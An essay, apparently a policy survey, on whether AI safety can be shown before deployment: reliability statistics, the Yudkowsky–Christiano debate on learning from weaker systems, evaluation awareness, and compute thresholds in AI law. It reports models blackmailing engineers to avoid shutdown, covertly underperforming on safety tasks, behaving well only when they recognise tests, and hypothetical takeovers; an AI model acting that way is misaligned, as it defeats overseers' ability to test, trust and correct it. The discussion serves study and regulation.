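After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing is one half, and the chance that it will run for another 9,000 is one in ten. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, engineers must first observe a billion hours without failure. An assessor who expects a million such hours after only a thousand hours of testing must have more or less believed the system would last that long before testing began.

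A good record with earlier products gives a little support for such a strong initial belief. If a company's last n products all met their target, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 11/12 after ten successes. The formula also applies only if the new product is just like the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are. A mathematical proof can also support that belief by showing that a program matches its formal description, but engineers still have to make sure that the description matches the world.

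Combining a company's record with a long failure-free test gives better evidence than either alone, but not dramatically better. In Littlewood and Strigini's approach, the assessor can take the belief that the record supports as the prior and then update it on the test. The record might support odds of ten to one and the test some thousands of hours, while the target is a billion hours.

They then accused the aviation authorities of avoiding the problem. The certification document for software acknowledged that no available method could confirm the billion-hour standard (10^-9 failures per flight hour), and asked for good practice and documentation instead. They paraphrased its position as requiring a very low probability of failure and then accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification". British nuclear guidance, more candidly, barred designers from ever assuming that safety-critical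 software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate safeguards.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the argument after twenty years and found it still valid. Targets had become even stricter. The protection system for a proposed British reactor had to fail less than once in 10^9 demands, whereas the limit for an earlier plant was once in 10^7. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but these raised doubts about whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that checked the results could detect every failure. AI developers who test at great scale face the same two doubts.

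In the review, Littlewood and Strigini also answered readers who had cited the 1993 paper as proof that nobody can ever justify a claim stronger than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They replied that they had set no such limit and that applying one limit to every system "would be absurd". How much engineers can show depends on the system, the evidence they can collect about it and what they know about similar systems. Other readers had concluded that since nobody can prove 10^-9, regulators were right not to ask for proof. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed and wanted regulators to state openly how much confidence the evidence supports, even if the answer is embarrassing, and then decide whether to accept the risk.

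That answer can be embarrassing indeed. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider an engineer who argues that a system fails at most once in 10^9 uses. Suppose regulators are 99 percent sure that the argument is sound, and think that if it is wrong the system could fail once in 1,000 uses. The risk on the next use is then at most

0.99 × 10^-9 + 0.01 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-5

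This is 10,000 times the official figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong, so a lower official figure would make almost no difference. For a misaligned system with critical capability, regulators might be unable to rule out a failure probability close to 1 if the argument is wrong. The same 99 percent confidence in the argument would then leave a risk of about 1 percent. Anyone who relies on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, faces the same problem.

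### Building confidence in small steps

If nobody can establish lifetime safety in advance, engineers can make a smaller claim, for example that a fleet of vehicles will probably operate safely for the next few months. They can then use those months as evidence for a longer period, and so on. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests reading the certification of airliners this way. About a thousand test flights are too few to establish the safety of the tens of millions that a successful type will make, but together with other evidence they may be enough to support a claim of safety for a small fleet over six months.

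In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini worked out how fast such a rollout can go, using self-driving vehicles as their example. A company would have to drive the vehicles 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they kill no more people per mile than American drivers do, though the more modest claim requires far fewer miles.

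Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors could defend all those numbers. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, they state only what they have evidence for, perhaps a 90 percent chance that the system has no dangerous fault. They then consider every prior that fits this statement and adopt the most pessimistic conclusion. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, caution that the worst prior depends on the claim being assessed, so a prior that is pessimistic for one claim may not be for another.

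The simplest case shows how this works. Let P be the chance that the system has no dangerous fault, and let q be its failure probability per trip if it has one. After T trips without an accident, the chance of F more is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T+F)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T]

The assessor looks for the q that makes the forecast as low as possible. A very high q barely lowers it, because such a system would almost certainly have crashed already. A very low q also barely lowers it, because the system would probably survive the future trips too. The lowest forecast therefore comes from a q in between. With P = 0.9 and F five times T, a system with that q had about a 69 percent chance of surviving this far, and the forecast is 94 percent.

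The next table, with figures from Bishop and colleagues, gives the initial confidence in a fault-free system that supports different amounts of further operation.

| Further operation, relative to accident-free operation so far | Initial confidence for a 95% chance of no accident | Initial confidence for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth as much | 50% | 86% |
| The same amount | 82% | 96% |
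| Five times as much | 92% | 98% |
| A hundred times as much | 95% | 99% |

An operator who is 92 percent confident can therefore let a fixed fleet run for ten more months after two months without an accident. If the fleet keeps growing at a steady rate, one accident-free year supports only about another year and a half of operation, because more vehicles use up the allowance faster. The last row shows that someone who wants to go far beyond past experience must already be almost as confident at the start as they want to be at the end.

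This is the most constructive answer to the testing problem, and regulators could build it into a rule by letting use expand only in steps that past operation supports. But it depends on conditions that AI systems often do not meet. The vehicle and the way people use it must stay the same, so evidence from summer driving is of little use for winter. If engineers change the vehicle, they must show that the change did not make it less safe. Old evidence may add little in new conditions. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 200 clean trials in the new conditions gave 84 percent confidence, and adding 1,000 from the old conditions raised it only to 90 percent, where it levelled off. An AI developer who trains a new model or gives the old one new powers changes the conditions in much the same way.

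The initial confidence is also a problem. Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to have much confidence that a self-driving system for public roads is free of dangerous faults, though they think such confidence is possible for a simple safety monitor in a mine or factory. It is hard to see how a developer could justify 92 percent confidence that a large neural network is free of such faults.

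Early failures must also be tolerable. A 95 percent target leaves up to a 5 percent chance of an accident in the period ahead, and an accident would end all confidence and stop the rollout. An accident with one of a few prototype cars is sad but tolerable, since a car can hurt only the people near it. But even one copy of a system with critical capability is too many unless it is reliably confined, so the rollout cannot start with a small exposure.

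### When a longer clean record lowers confidence

All these calculations assume that trials are independent or nearly so. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) examined what happens if an assessor has slight doubts about this. They took a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, which British engineers had used for part of a reactor's protection system, and supposed that the assessor saw a 5 percent chance that good results tend to come in clusters. As failure-free tests accumulated, worst-case confidence in the system rose at first, then fell towards zero.

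The reason is that even a system that meets the target should fail sooner or later. If it fails once in 20,000 demands, its chance of passing a million independent tests is about 2 × 10^-22. So after a million clean tests, the assessor has to consider whether something is wrong with the tests. For example, they may be too easy, or the checking program may be missing failures. In the extreme case where every test repeats the result of the first, a system that falls just short of the target has a 99.99 percent chance of passing any number of them.

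Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which the decline largely disappears if the assessor has grounds for thinking that the system may have no faults, since a faultless system would explain the clean record. The decline is also the worst case that the assessor's beliefs allow, and other assessors may reasonably be less pessimistic. But more tests of the same kind cannot remove suspicion about the tests. Someone has to examine the tests themselves, for instance by planting known faults to see whether the checking program catches them. AI testers have another reason for suspicion, because a model that recognised tests and behaved well only during them could produce a clean record of any length.

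## Whether experience with weaker AI systems carries over to stronger ones

Even a perfect test record covers only the system that developers tested and the situations they tested it in. Sensible developers choose situations in which the system could not take control if it tried, but a rule has to work for a system that could. People who have thought about this for years disagree about how well the evidence carries over to such a system, and their views on what rules can achieve depend largely on their answers.

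### The argument that the first attempt must succeed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks it does not carry over nearly well enough. He gave his reasons in 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay on alignment, which is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. The part that matters for rules comes to this:

1. Developers can safely train and test an AI system only where people would survive its failures.
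2. Sooner or later someone will run a system whose failure people would not survive.
3. These two situations differ in ways that change how a system behaves.
4. So alignment methods must work the first time anyone relies on them in a system that could take over, and nobody can test that directly beforehand.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition. Developers train a model by watching what it does and correcting it, but they cannot let it kill its operators in order to train it not to.

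Premise 2 is mostly about politics. Yudkowsky argues that a developer could stay safe by building only weak systems, but this would not stop another company from building something lethal six months later. He expects about five other groups to gain the ability to destroy the world within two years of the first group gaining it. A rule that bound everyone would weaken this premise, but he thinks it would only delay the danger unless progress in both chips and algorithms stopped worldwide.

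Most of the disagreement is about premise 3. Yudkowsky argues that a more capable system has options that a weaker one lacks, and that some faults will not appear until those options exist. One such fault is a system deliberately making itself look better aligned than it is. He guesses that about half of all alignment problems will appear before this one. If so, the other half will first appear after systems have started to mislead the researchers looking for them. He offers no evidence for this figure beyond his guess.

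Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed the point in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*. In their example, people want to know whether a colleague, Bob, would make a safe dictator, so they first let him play dictator of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the real job, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

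Researchers could try to trick a weaker AI into believing that it controls the army. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than the one they are worried about, and that hearing about a weapon is different from building one and understanding it in detail. The one solution they see is a theory of how AI minds work that is good enough to predict what a system would do with real power. Space probe engineers sometimes succeed on the first attempt because they have theories that good, but AI researchers have no comparable theory.

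In another example from the supplement, aliens offer Earth great wealth for making one interstellar delivery, but will destroy the planet if the delivery fails. Physicists have just discovered Newton's mechanics, which has passed a thousand tests, and they want a regulator to let them launch. The only evidence against the theory is a few small anomalies, such as a slight unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. Newton's mechanics breaks down at the speeds involved, so the regulator ought to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any realistic regulator could tell, which is partly why they want the world to give up building superintelligence rather than build it under supervision.

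Yudkowsky does not claim that alignment is impossible. He writes in the MIRI essay that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. His standard for success is low, since he would accept a powerful system with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also agrees that researchers can first gather all sorts of information from weaker systems.

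Premise 3 does not by itself show that today's methods will fail. Every test differs from real use, but many are still useful, such as firing birds into jet engines. To show that alignment methods will fail, Yudkowsky needs to know how trained systems generalise to new situations, and he knows that no better than his critics do. But a legislature that wants a reliable rule needs grounds for believing that the methods will work, and a lack of proof that they will fail is a poor substitute.

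### How trial and error can fail quietly

Yudkowsky's argument depends on AI becoming much more capable. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) describes how trial and error can fail even without that increase in capability.

Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gives the example of a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers make the program fail silently, so the dashboard improves but customers have the same problems as before. Wentworth thinks that training on human feedback has a similar effect. People penalise the mistakes they notice, so training removes those and leaves the ones people tend to overlook. This can happen even if the model is neither clever nor deceptive.

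People may also not know what to look for. Someone might ask an AI for a cheap fusion generator, get a working design, and publish it without thinking to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol is a real example. It made engines run more smoothly, but the damage it did took decades of large-scale use to show, and no short laboratory test could have revealed it.

Asking an AI for warnings helps only if people can check them. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching a stranger make gunpowder. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another promises that it will let him see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell who is right, and the obvious experiment is dangerous. AI developers may face a similar problem. Christiano predicted in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* that people will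 soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI systems to review other AI systems.

A rule that requires a certain test score puts the regulator in the executive's position. A developer whose model fails will keep training it until it passes, and the easiest way to raise the score may be a change that makes the fault harder to see. Regulators could reduce this problem by keeping some tests secret and requiring developers to disclose the faults they found and how they fixed them.

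Wentworth argues that if trial and error works for alignment, humanity will probably survive anyway, so researchers should concentrate on the cases where it fails. That is a sensible way to choose research projects, but it isn't evidence that those cases are likely. Feedback can also work partially, as it did when people eventually realised that lead was harming them and removed it from petrol, although very late.

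### The case that the lessons carry over

Christiano (2022) thinks people can learn a lot about alignment from experiments and failures before the first critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he agrees with Yudkowsky that alignment has to succeed on that try, and that powerful AI systems could well disempower humanity permanently, perhaps in an abrupt coup. But he accuses Yudkowsky of treating the need to succeed on that try as if it meant that people can learn nothing about alignment beforehand.

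One reason to expect experience with weaker systems to carry over is that abilities grow gradually. Developers keep training and correcting their systems as the systems improve, so no method has to work across a single huge jump in ability. Before any AI can design the molecular machines in Yudkowsky's scenarios, another will have done something slightly less impressive. Christiano doubts that a system could hide its abilities until then, because training strongly favours systems that visibly do impressive things.

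He also thinks researchers can study deception early. Even if half of all alignment problems appear only after systems learn to deceive, he replies, this makes little difference to humanity's chances, because researchers have to solve deception anyway to succeed, and once they do, they can see the remaining problems. He adds that by the time AI systems can double the pace of AI research, they should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research.

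Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked on safety at OpenAI, made a similar case against the book in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (Barak, 2025). He objects to the sharp line the book draws between the time before superintelligence and the time after. Today's systems are better than people at some things and worse at others, and he expects them to overtake people in one skill after another, with no single moment of transition. Bob would work as an intern, then as a manager, then perhaps as the real mayor of a town, and people would see how he did in each job.

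Barak argues that such a sequence of systems would give no warning only if some model acquired secret goals, cared only about taking over, regarded later models as its allies and behaved perfectly until one of them was strong enough. It would have to hide its intentions perfectly despite being imperfect at everything else. He finds this very unlikely and expects a series of increasingly large failures. People might explain them all away, but they would then have missed many chances to respond.

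In an earlier essay, *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, Barak argued that if future systems are largely scaled-up versions of current ones, a safety method that shows no sign of working today will probably not work later either. He also pointed out that aviation took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre about a hundredfold, and that AI developers do not have that long.

People at the AI companies say much the same in public. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer for its March 2026 article *No, alignment isn’t solved* that the company can develop its safeguards step by step along with its models. The article also quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety because he thinks current methods will be enough. He argues that developers can fail many times and recover, because progress has been smooth and new models are too expensive for any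 one of them to gain a decisive lead. Progress has become much faster since the article appeared, though faster progress can still be smooth.

Researchers also produce faults on purpose by setting up artificial situations in which a real model misbehaves. They then measure how easily the fault arises and which remedies work. They call these models "model organisms", after the fruit flies that biologists study for convenience. In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky says such work helps to the extent that researchers foresee the dangerous problems, manage to produce them early, and find solutions that still work when the problems arise for real. A regulator could require developers to test for every fault on a published list, but nobody could promise that the list was complete.

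Christiano concedes that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures will not force them to solve it. Boiler owners, by contrast, lost their own property when a boiler exploded. Christiano thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but hardly changes the scientific one. If he is right, developers could learn the necessary lessons from weaker systems but nothing forces them to, and a rule could add that pressure. If Yudkowsky is right, such a rule would not be enough, even if it made every developer learn all it could from weaker systems.

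### Whether gradual progress closes the gap

Yudkowsky replied to Barak in the comments that gradual progress does not remove the problem. He argued that people can observe failures and learn from them only up to a certain point, after which "failure kills the observer". However slowly developers reach that point, methods they have tested only before it will have to work after it.

Barak answered that researchers who have dealt with earlier faults only need to handle the next one, which will be slightly worse than the last. In his view, they don't have to infer how a system capable of takeover will behave from a chatbot that gives away a drug recipe. Yudkowsky's defenders in the thread thought that attempting a takeover was a separate kind of problem, because a sensible system would not try until it expected to win.

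Another commenter made this more precise by comparing two levels of ability. Let X be the level at which AI systems with secret goals can reliably hide them, and Y the level at which such systems could take over together. If Y is far above X, researchers can study only the systems below X, which hide their goals badly and probably differ in important ways from those that hide their goals well. If Y is below X, researchers have a good chance of catching some system in the act while their methods still work. People might also get a warning if a system tried to take over early, for instance because it saw only a 10 percent chance of success but expected a stronger rival soon.

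This seems a more useful way to state the disagreement than asking whether progress is smooth, because progress could be smooth and X could still come years before Y. Researchers can also learn something about X by training a model to conceal a fault and asking auditors who don't know what the fault is to find it. When good auditors can no longer find planted faults, a clean audit is worth little, and a rule could require developers to stop at that point. Y is much harder to estimate, since it depends on human defences as well as the AI.

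The gap also exists within a single model. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls a situation a "dangerous input" if the AI could successfully go rogue in it. A developer who has tested a model only on safe inputs and then gives it control of a company's computers may have exposed it to dangerous inputs without making it any more capable. A rule that requires new tests only for new models would therefore miss some important changes.

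Evan Hubinger (2025) thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned, but he remains very worried about later systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay he adapted from a document for his colleagues at Anthropic, he says he would hesitate if he had to choose between the considered values of one Claude model and those of an ordinary person, but would probably pick Claude's.

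One reader of Barak's essay proposed a condition that is almost specific enough to write into law. Before developers build anything stronger, their current models should fail close to zero percent of the time on alignment tasks that are within the models' ability. For example, the models should almost never lie in their written reasoning or delete a whole codebase. This rule is appealing because failing it would be very informative. If methods do not work where feedback is plentiful, it is hard to believe they will work where there is none. Passing would be weaker evidence, and the reader said it would probably not change their overall view.

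### Models that recognise tests

Testing an AI system in a safe setting is even less useful if the system can tell that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to judge which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, against 0.92 for people. Both did better on transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks than on chats, and agent tests are the most relevant to a loss of control.

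Recognising a test is a problem only if it changes the model's behaviour, and Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that it does. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of rules against covert behaviour, such as withholding information that matters to the task. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and further experiments indicated that this awareness lowered the rate. Part of the drop was therefore probably a real improvement and part came from the model recognising the test, but the overall rates don't show how much each contributed.

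A little arithmetic shows how this could mislead a regulator. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction m of real tasks, recognises a fraction r of tests, and behaves perfectly in every test it recognises. The misbehaviour rate that testers observe is

m × (1 − r)

Suppose a model misbehaves 2 percent of the time in real use but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 95 percent of tests, testers observe misbehaviour in 0.1 percent of them, a twentieth of the true rate. If the next model misbehaves just as often in real use but recognises 99 percent of tests, they observe 0.02 percent, a fivefold improvement in the score. A rule that permits stronger systems when scores improve would not distinguish better test recognition from better alignment.

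Researchers have mostly relied on a model's written reasoning to tell whether it recognises a test, but this is becoming less dependable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model might soon recognise a test and leave no trace of this in its written reasoning, so Lindsey's team is working on ways to monitor the model's internal activity. A rule could require testers to report both a model's score and how often it recognises tests, but researchers would first have to make internal monitoring reliable.

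Models can also do badly on purpose. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra covertly underperforms on some safety research tasks, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #194* also noted. This finding counts somewhat against Christiano's expectation that training would eliminate systems that hold back, and is a problem for any rule that exempts a model because it scored low on dangerous abilities.

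### Which alignment training carried over

The best recent evidence on how training generalises comes from Anthropic. In 2025 its researchers put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 percent of trials. *Teaching Claude why*, the company's summary, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test.

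Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used older Claude models to examine which kinds of training had helped. Training a model on situations much like the test raised its test score but did not improve its results in separate audits of its behaviour. They also trained a model to advise users facing ethical dilemmas, in which the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. This reduced the model's misbehaviour in the test to about zero, even though in the test the model itself had something to lose, rather than advising someone else. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well.

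Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that blackmail fell from 22 percent to 3 percent when the training answers included ethical reasoning, but only to 15 percent when the researchers left the reasoning out of the same answers. About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of advice on dilemmas, which was less similar to the test, worked as well as 85 million tokens of material that imitated it.

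These results support Christiano and Barak, since a lesson from one kind of situation carried over to a rather different one. They are less encouraging for a rule that relies on test scores, because two models could get the same perfect score, one by learning something general and the other by practising on near copies of the test, and only the separate audits would reveal the difference. A regulator who published a test and a pass mark would encourage developers to train models on near copies of the test. It would make more sense to assess models in situations unlike any in their training, and to ask developers how they achieved the score.

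Seven months later Lindsey, at the same company, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two reports are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues were looking for the methods that worked best. Together they suggest that only some training carries over, and that developers mostly find out which by trying. Lindsey's team once aimed mainly to understand fully how neural networks work, which is roughly the theory Yudkowsky and Soares think people would need. The team has since shifted its priorities substantially towards research that could help within about 18 months.

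Regulators could encourage work on such a theory by asking developers to predict, before each new model is tested, how it will behave in unfamiliar situations. A long run of correct predictions would be better evidence than a long run of good scores, because a developer can get good scores without understanding why. Even so, all the evidence so far concerns generalisation from one safe situation to another, since the model had no real chance of taking over anything in any of these experiments.

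### The size of each step is a choice

How far experience with weaker AI systems has to carry over depends partly on policy. If developers release a slightly stronger model, study it for a long time and give it new powers one at a time, the lessons from each generation only have to hold for a slightly more capable one. Rushing widens the gap between the systems developers have studied and the ones they release.

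Anthropic's chief executive adopted a version of this view in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the alignment of the models available then was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that current models can teach researchers much about what can go wrong. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In November he proposed that legislation should include speed limits on AI that improves itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he explains why he still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

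A speed limit on AI development has to cover both how much capability increases from one model to the next and how much time passes between them. In 2025 Barak used a rough trend in which the length of the tasks AI can complete quadruples every year. At that rate, a company that released a model every three months would increase the task length by a factor of about 1.4 (4^(1/4)) with each model. If progress became twice as fast, so that task length grew sixteenfold in a year, each model on the same schedule would double the task length. The company could bring the factor back to 1.4 by releasing a model every six weeks, but researchers would then have half as long to learn from each one.

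Christiano, the leading advocate of learning from weaker systems, now worries most about having too little time. He opened his lectures in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He put the chance at roughly 50 percent if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, though he stressed that any such number is a subjective opinion. In an interview quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he estimated the risk over the next year at closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers press ahead without precautions that slow them down. He doubts that risk assessment is mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong. None of this contradicts what he wrote in 2022, since researchers can learn a lot from weaker systems only if they have time to study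 them before stronger ones arrive.

Increasing AI capability in smaller steps helps most with faults that grow gradually, such as a tendency to cheat. It helps much less if a system behaves well until it can overcome human control, because its behavior could then change abruptly after one small step. A cautious regulator would want to go slowly in either case, but would rely on this only as long as auditors could still find hidden faults.

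Someone also has to choose the pace of AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom and make the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf does not want the industry to regulate itself. If a legislature set the pace instead, it would have to decide what counts as one step, and the answer would depend on whether it measured the length of tasks, the computation used in training or the powers that people hand to the system.

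## Defining in advance what a rule applies to

A rule written in advance, such as a law that sets the pace of AI development, needs a trigger, which is a condition that a developer can check before any harm has happened. Nobody can measure a system's danger directly, so lawmakers use a proxy, such as the amount of computation used in training. Aloha Airlines also relied on a proxy when it scheduled maintenance by flight hours, and investigators discovered that this was the wrong measure after a fuselage tore. When a failure can't be tested, the proxy has to be right the first time, or at least err on the side of safety.

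### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. Everyone agrees that a car is a vehicle, but people could argue about bicycles, toy cars or aeroplanes. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), uses Hart's park to explain a different problem, that a rule can fail to match its purpose even if everyone agrees on what "vehicle" means. If the council only wanted to protect visitors from diesel fumes, the rule is *over-inclusive*, because it also keeps out electric cars. If the council wanted to stop loud music, the rule is *under-inclusive*, because people can still carry a loudspeaker into the park.

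A proxy can be worth having despite such errors. "Drive safely" expresses the purpose of traffic law better than a limit of 55 miles per hour does, since some people drive safely at 60 or dangerously at 40. But drivers and police can both read a speedometer, and they would often disagree about what is safe.

LawAI calls a proxy that fails its purpose "governance misspecification", a term adapted from AI research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming it would collect them by racing. Instead, the agent scored more by circling in one spot, and it never finished the course. Points were a reasonable measure of racing until an agent was trained to maximise them. Similarly, a reasonable proxy in a legal definition can fail when companies try hard to stay outside that definition.

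### A speed limit for supercomputers

American export controls on supercomputers relied on a proxy that became outdated. In the 1990s, the government wanted to stop hostile countries from using fast computers to design missiles and nuclear weapons. Officials could not measure how useful a computer would be to a weapons designer, so they used its speed instead, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

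In 1991 the controls applied above 195 MTOPS. The Clinton administration raised the limit to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, then to 20,000, 28,000 and 85,000 in 2000. The last figure is about 436 times the first, so on average the limit doubled roughly once a year. Foreign manufacturers were selling ever faster computers, and a limit that had once covered rare machines soon covered ordinary ones. By then it was costing American firms sales and doing little to keep the computers from anyone.

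Raising the limit dealt with this for a while, but in the late 1990s engineers learned to link many ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. Under the 1996 limit, a buyer could have linked eight uncontrolled machines, each rated at 1,000 MTOPS, into a system with a nominal rating of 8,000. No limit would work any longer, because a lower one would only have made buyers link more and smaller machines, and a higher one would have controlled even less. The government still kept MTOPS until 2006, when it adopted a different measure. LawAI counts nearly seven years in which MTOPS had no significant relation to the purpose of the controls.

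Officials therefore faced two problems. A diligent agency could replace a number that was out of date. But when the quantity itself no longer tracked the danger, the agency had to notice this and find another quantity, which took much longer.

### The wrong word

Rules without numbers can fail too. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". Soviet engineers then built a missile that entered an orbital path but hit its target before completing a full circle. The missile was legal because an object is not in orbit until it has gone round once, but it could evade the American early-warning system. The Americans eventually extended the system to detect such missiles, and in 1979 the Soviets agreed to a ban that explicitly named them.

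When Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, it wrongly expected digital tape recorders to become common in American homes. The act made buyers of digital recording equipment pay a royalty, but its definition of a digital recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, the court found that the act did not cover the device because it copied music from a hard drive. The judges acknowledged that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act" but concluded that the plain wording required it.

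Nevada's legislature made the opposite mistake in 2011 with the first American law on driverless cars. Its definition of an autonomous vehicle also covered cars with automatic collision avoidance, which many new models had. The legislature had to repeal the law and write a more detailed definition to avoid effectively banning those cars.

People could correct all these mistakes, even if late. The Soviet missile is the most worrying precedent for AI because a capable party was looking for a gap, found one quickly and gained a possible first-strike advantage while it lasted.

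### Compute thresholds in current law

Most laws on advanced AI use a *compute threshold*, the amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic. Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, so training computation is a rough proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for danger.

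Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A German magazine article, Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, cites an Austrian regulator's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3 405B, an open model Meta released in 2024. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The bill amending New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in March 2026, contains the same threshold as California's law (New York State Senate, 2026).

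| Law | Compute threshold | Other tests | Who can change the threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | The Commission can also classify a model by its capabilities | The Commission | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | More duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | The legislature, with yearly official advice from 2027 | In effect since January 2026 |
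| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | More duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | The legislature, with yearly official advice from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Compute suits a rule that must work before harm occurs because developers know roughly how much they will use before they start training, which is earlier than anyone could test the finished model. Under SB 53, anyone who has begun training a model and intends to use more compute than the threshold counts as a frontier developer. The legislature also told the state's Department of Technology to favour definitions that developers can apply early and that outsiders can verify.

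### How a model can be dangerous and still fall below the line

As researchers find more efficient methods, the computation needed to reach a given ability falls. If it falls by a factor g every year, an ability that takes C operations today will take

C / g^t

after t years. Suppose, as an illustration, that g is 3. An ability that now takes 10^26 operations would take 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after, which is well below the American thresholds and almost below the European one. Computation also gets cheaper. LawAI cites a case in which the cost of training a simple image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021, a 200-fold drop that reflects both trends. So the same threshold gradually covers more developers while missing more of the capable models.

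This had begun to matter by late 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations, and that none from the Chinese developer DeepSeek did. Yet a US government testing centre had found DeepSeek's models far easier to hijack, or to prompt into bypassing their safety training, than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Distillation opens another gap, because a developer can train a large model and then train a much smaller one to imitate its answers. The small model can gain much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the computation. The original RAISE bill, in the text from the New York State Senate, covered any model distilled from a frontier model, but the amended act does not. Both states count the computation that a developer uses to modify an existing model, but their laws do not mention the computation used to train a separate teacher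 model. Counting the teacher's computation would cover distilled models, but it could also cover harmless ones, such as an invoice-sorting system that a small firm trains on a few thousand answers from a frontier model.

Models can also use computation after training. Many now work on a hard problem for minutes or hours before answering, and a developer can run thousands of copies together. All three laws count only training, including later rounds of it, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations stays below the American threshold however long it runs before answering. This looks uncomfortably like the 1990s, when buyers got their computing power by clustering machines while the controlled quantity stayed low.

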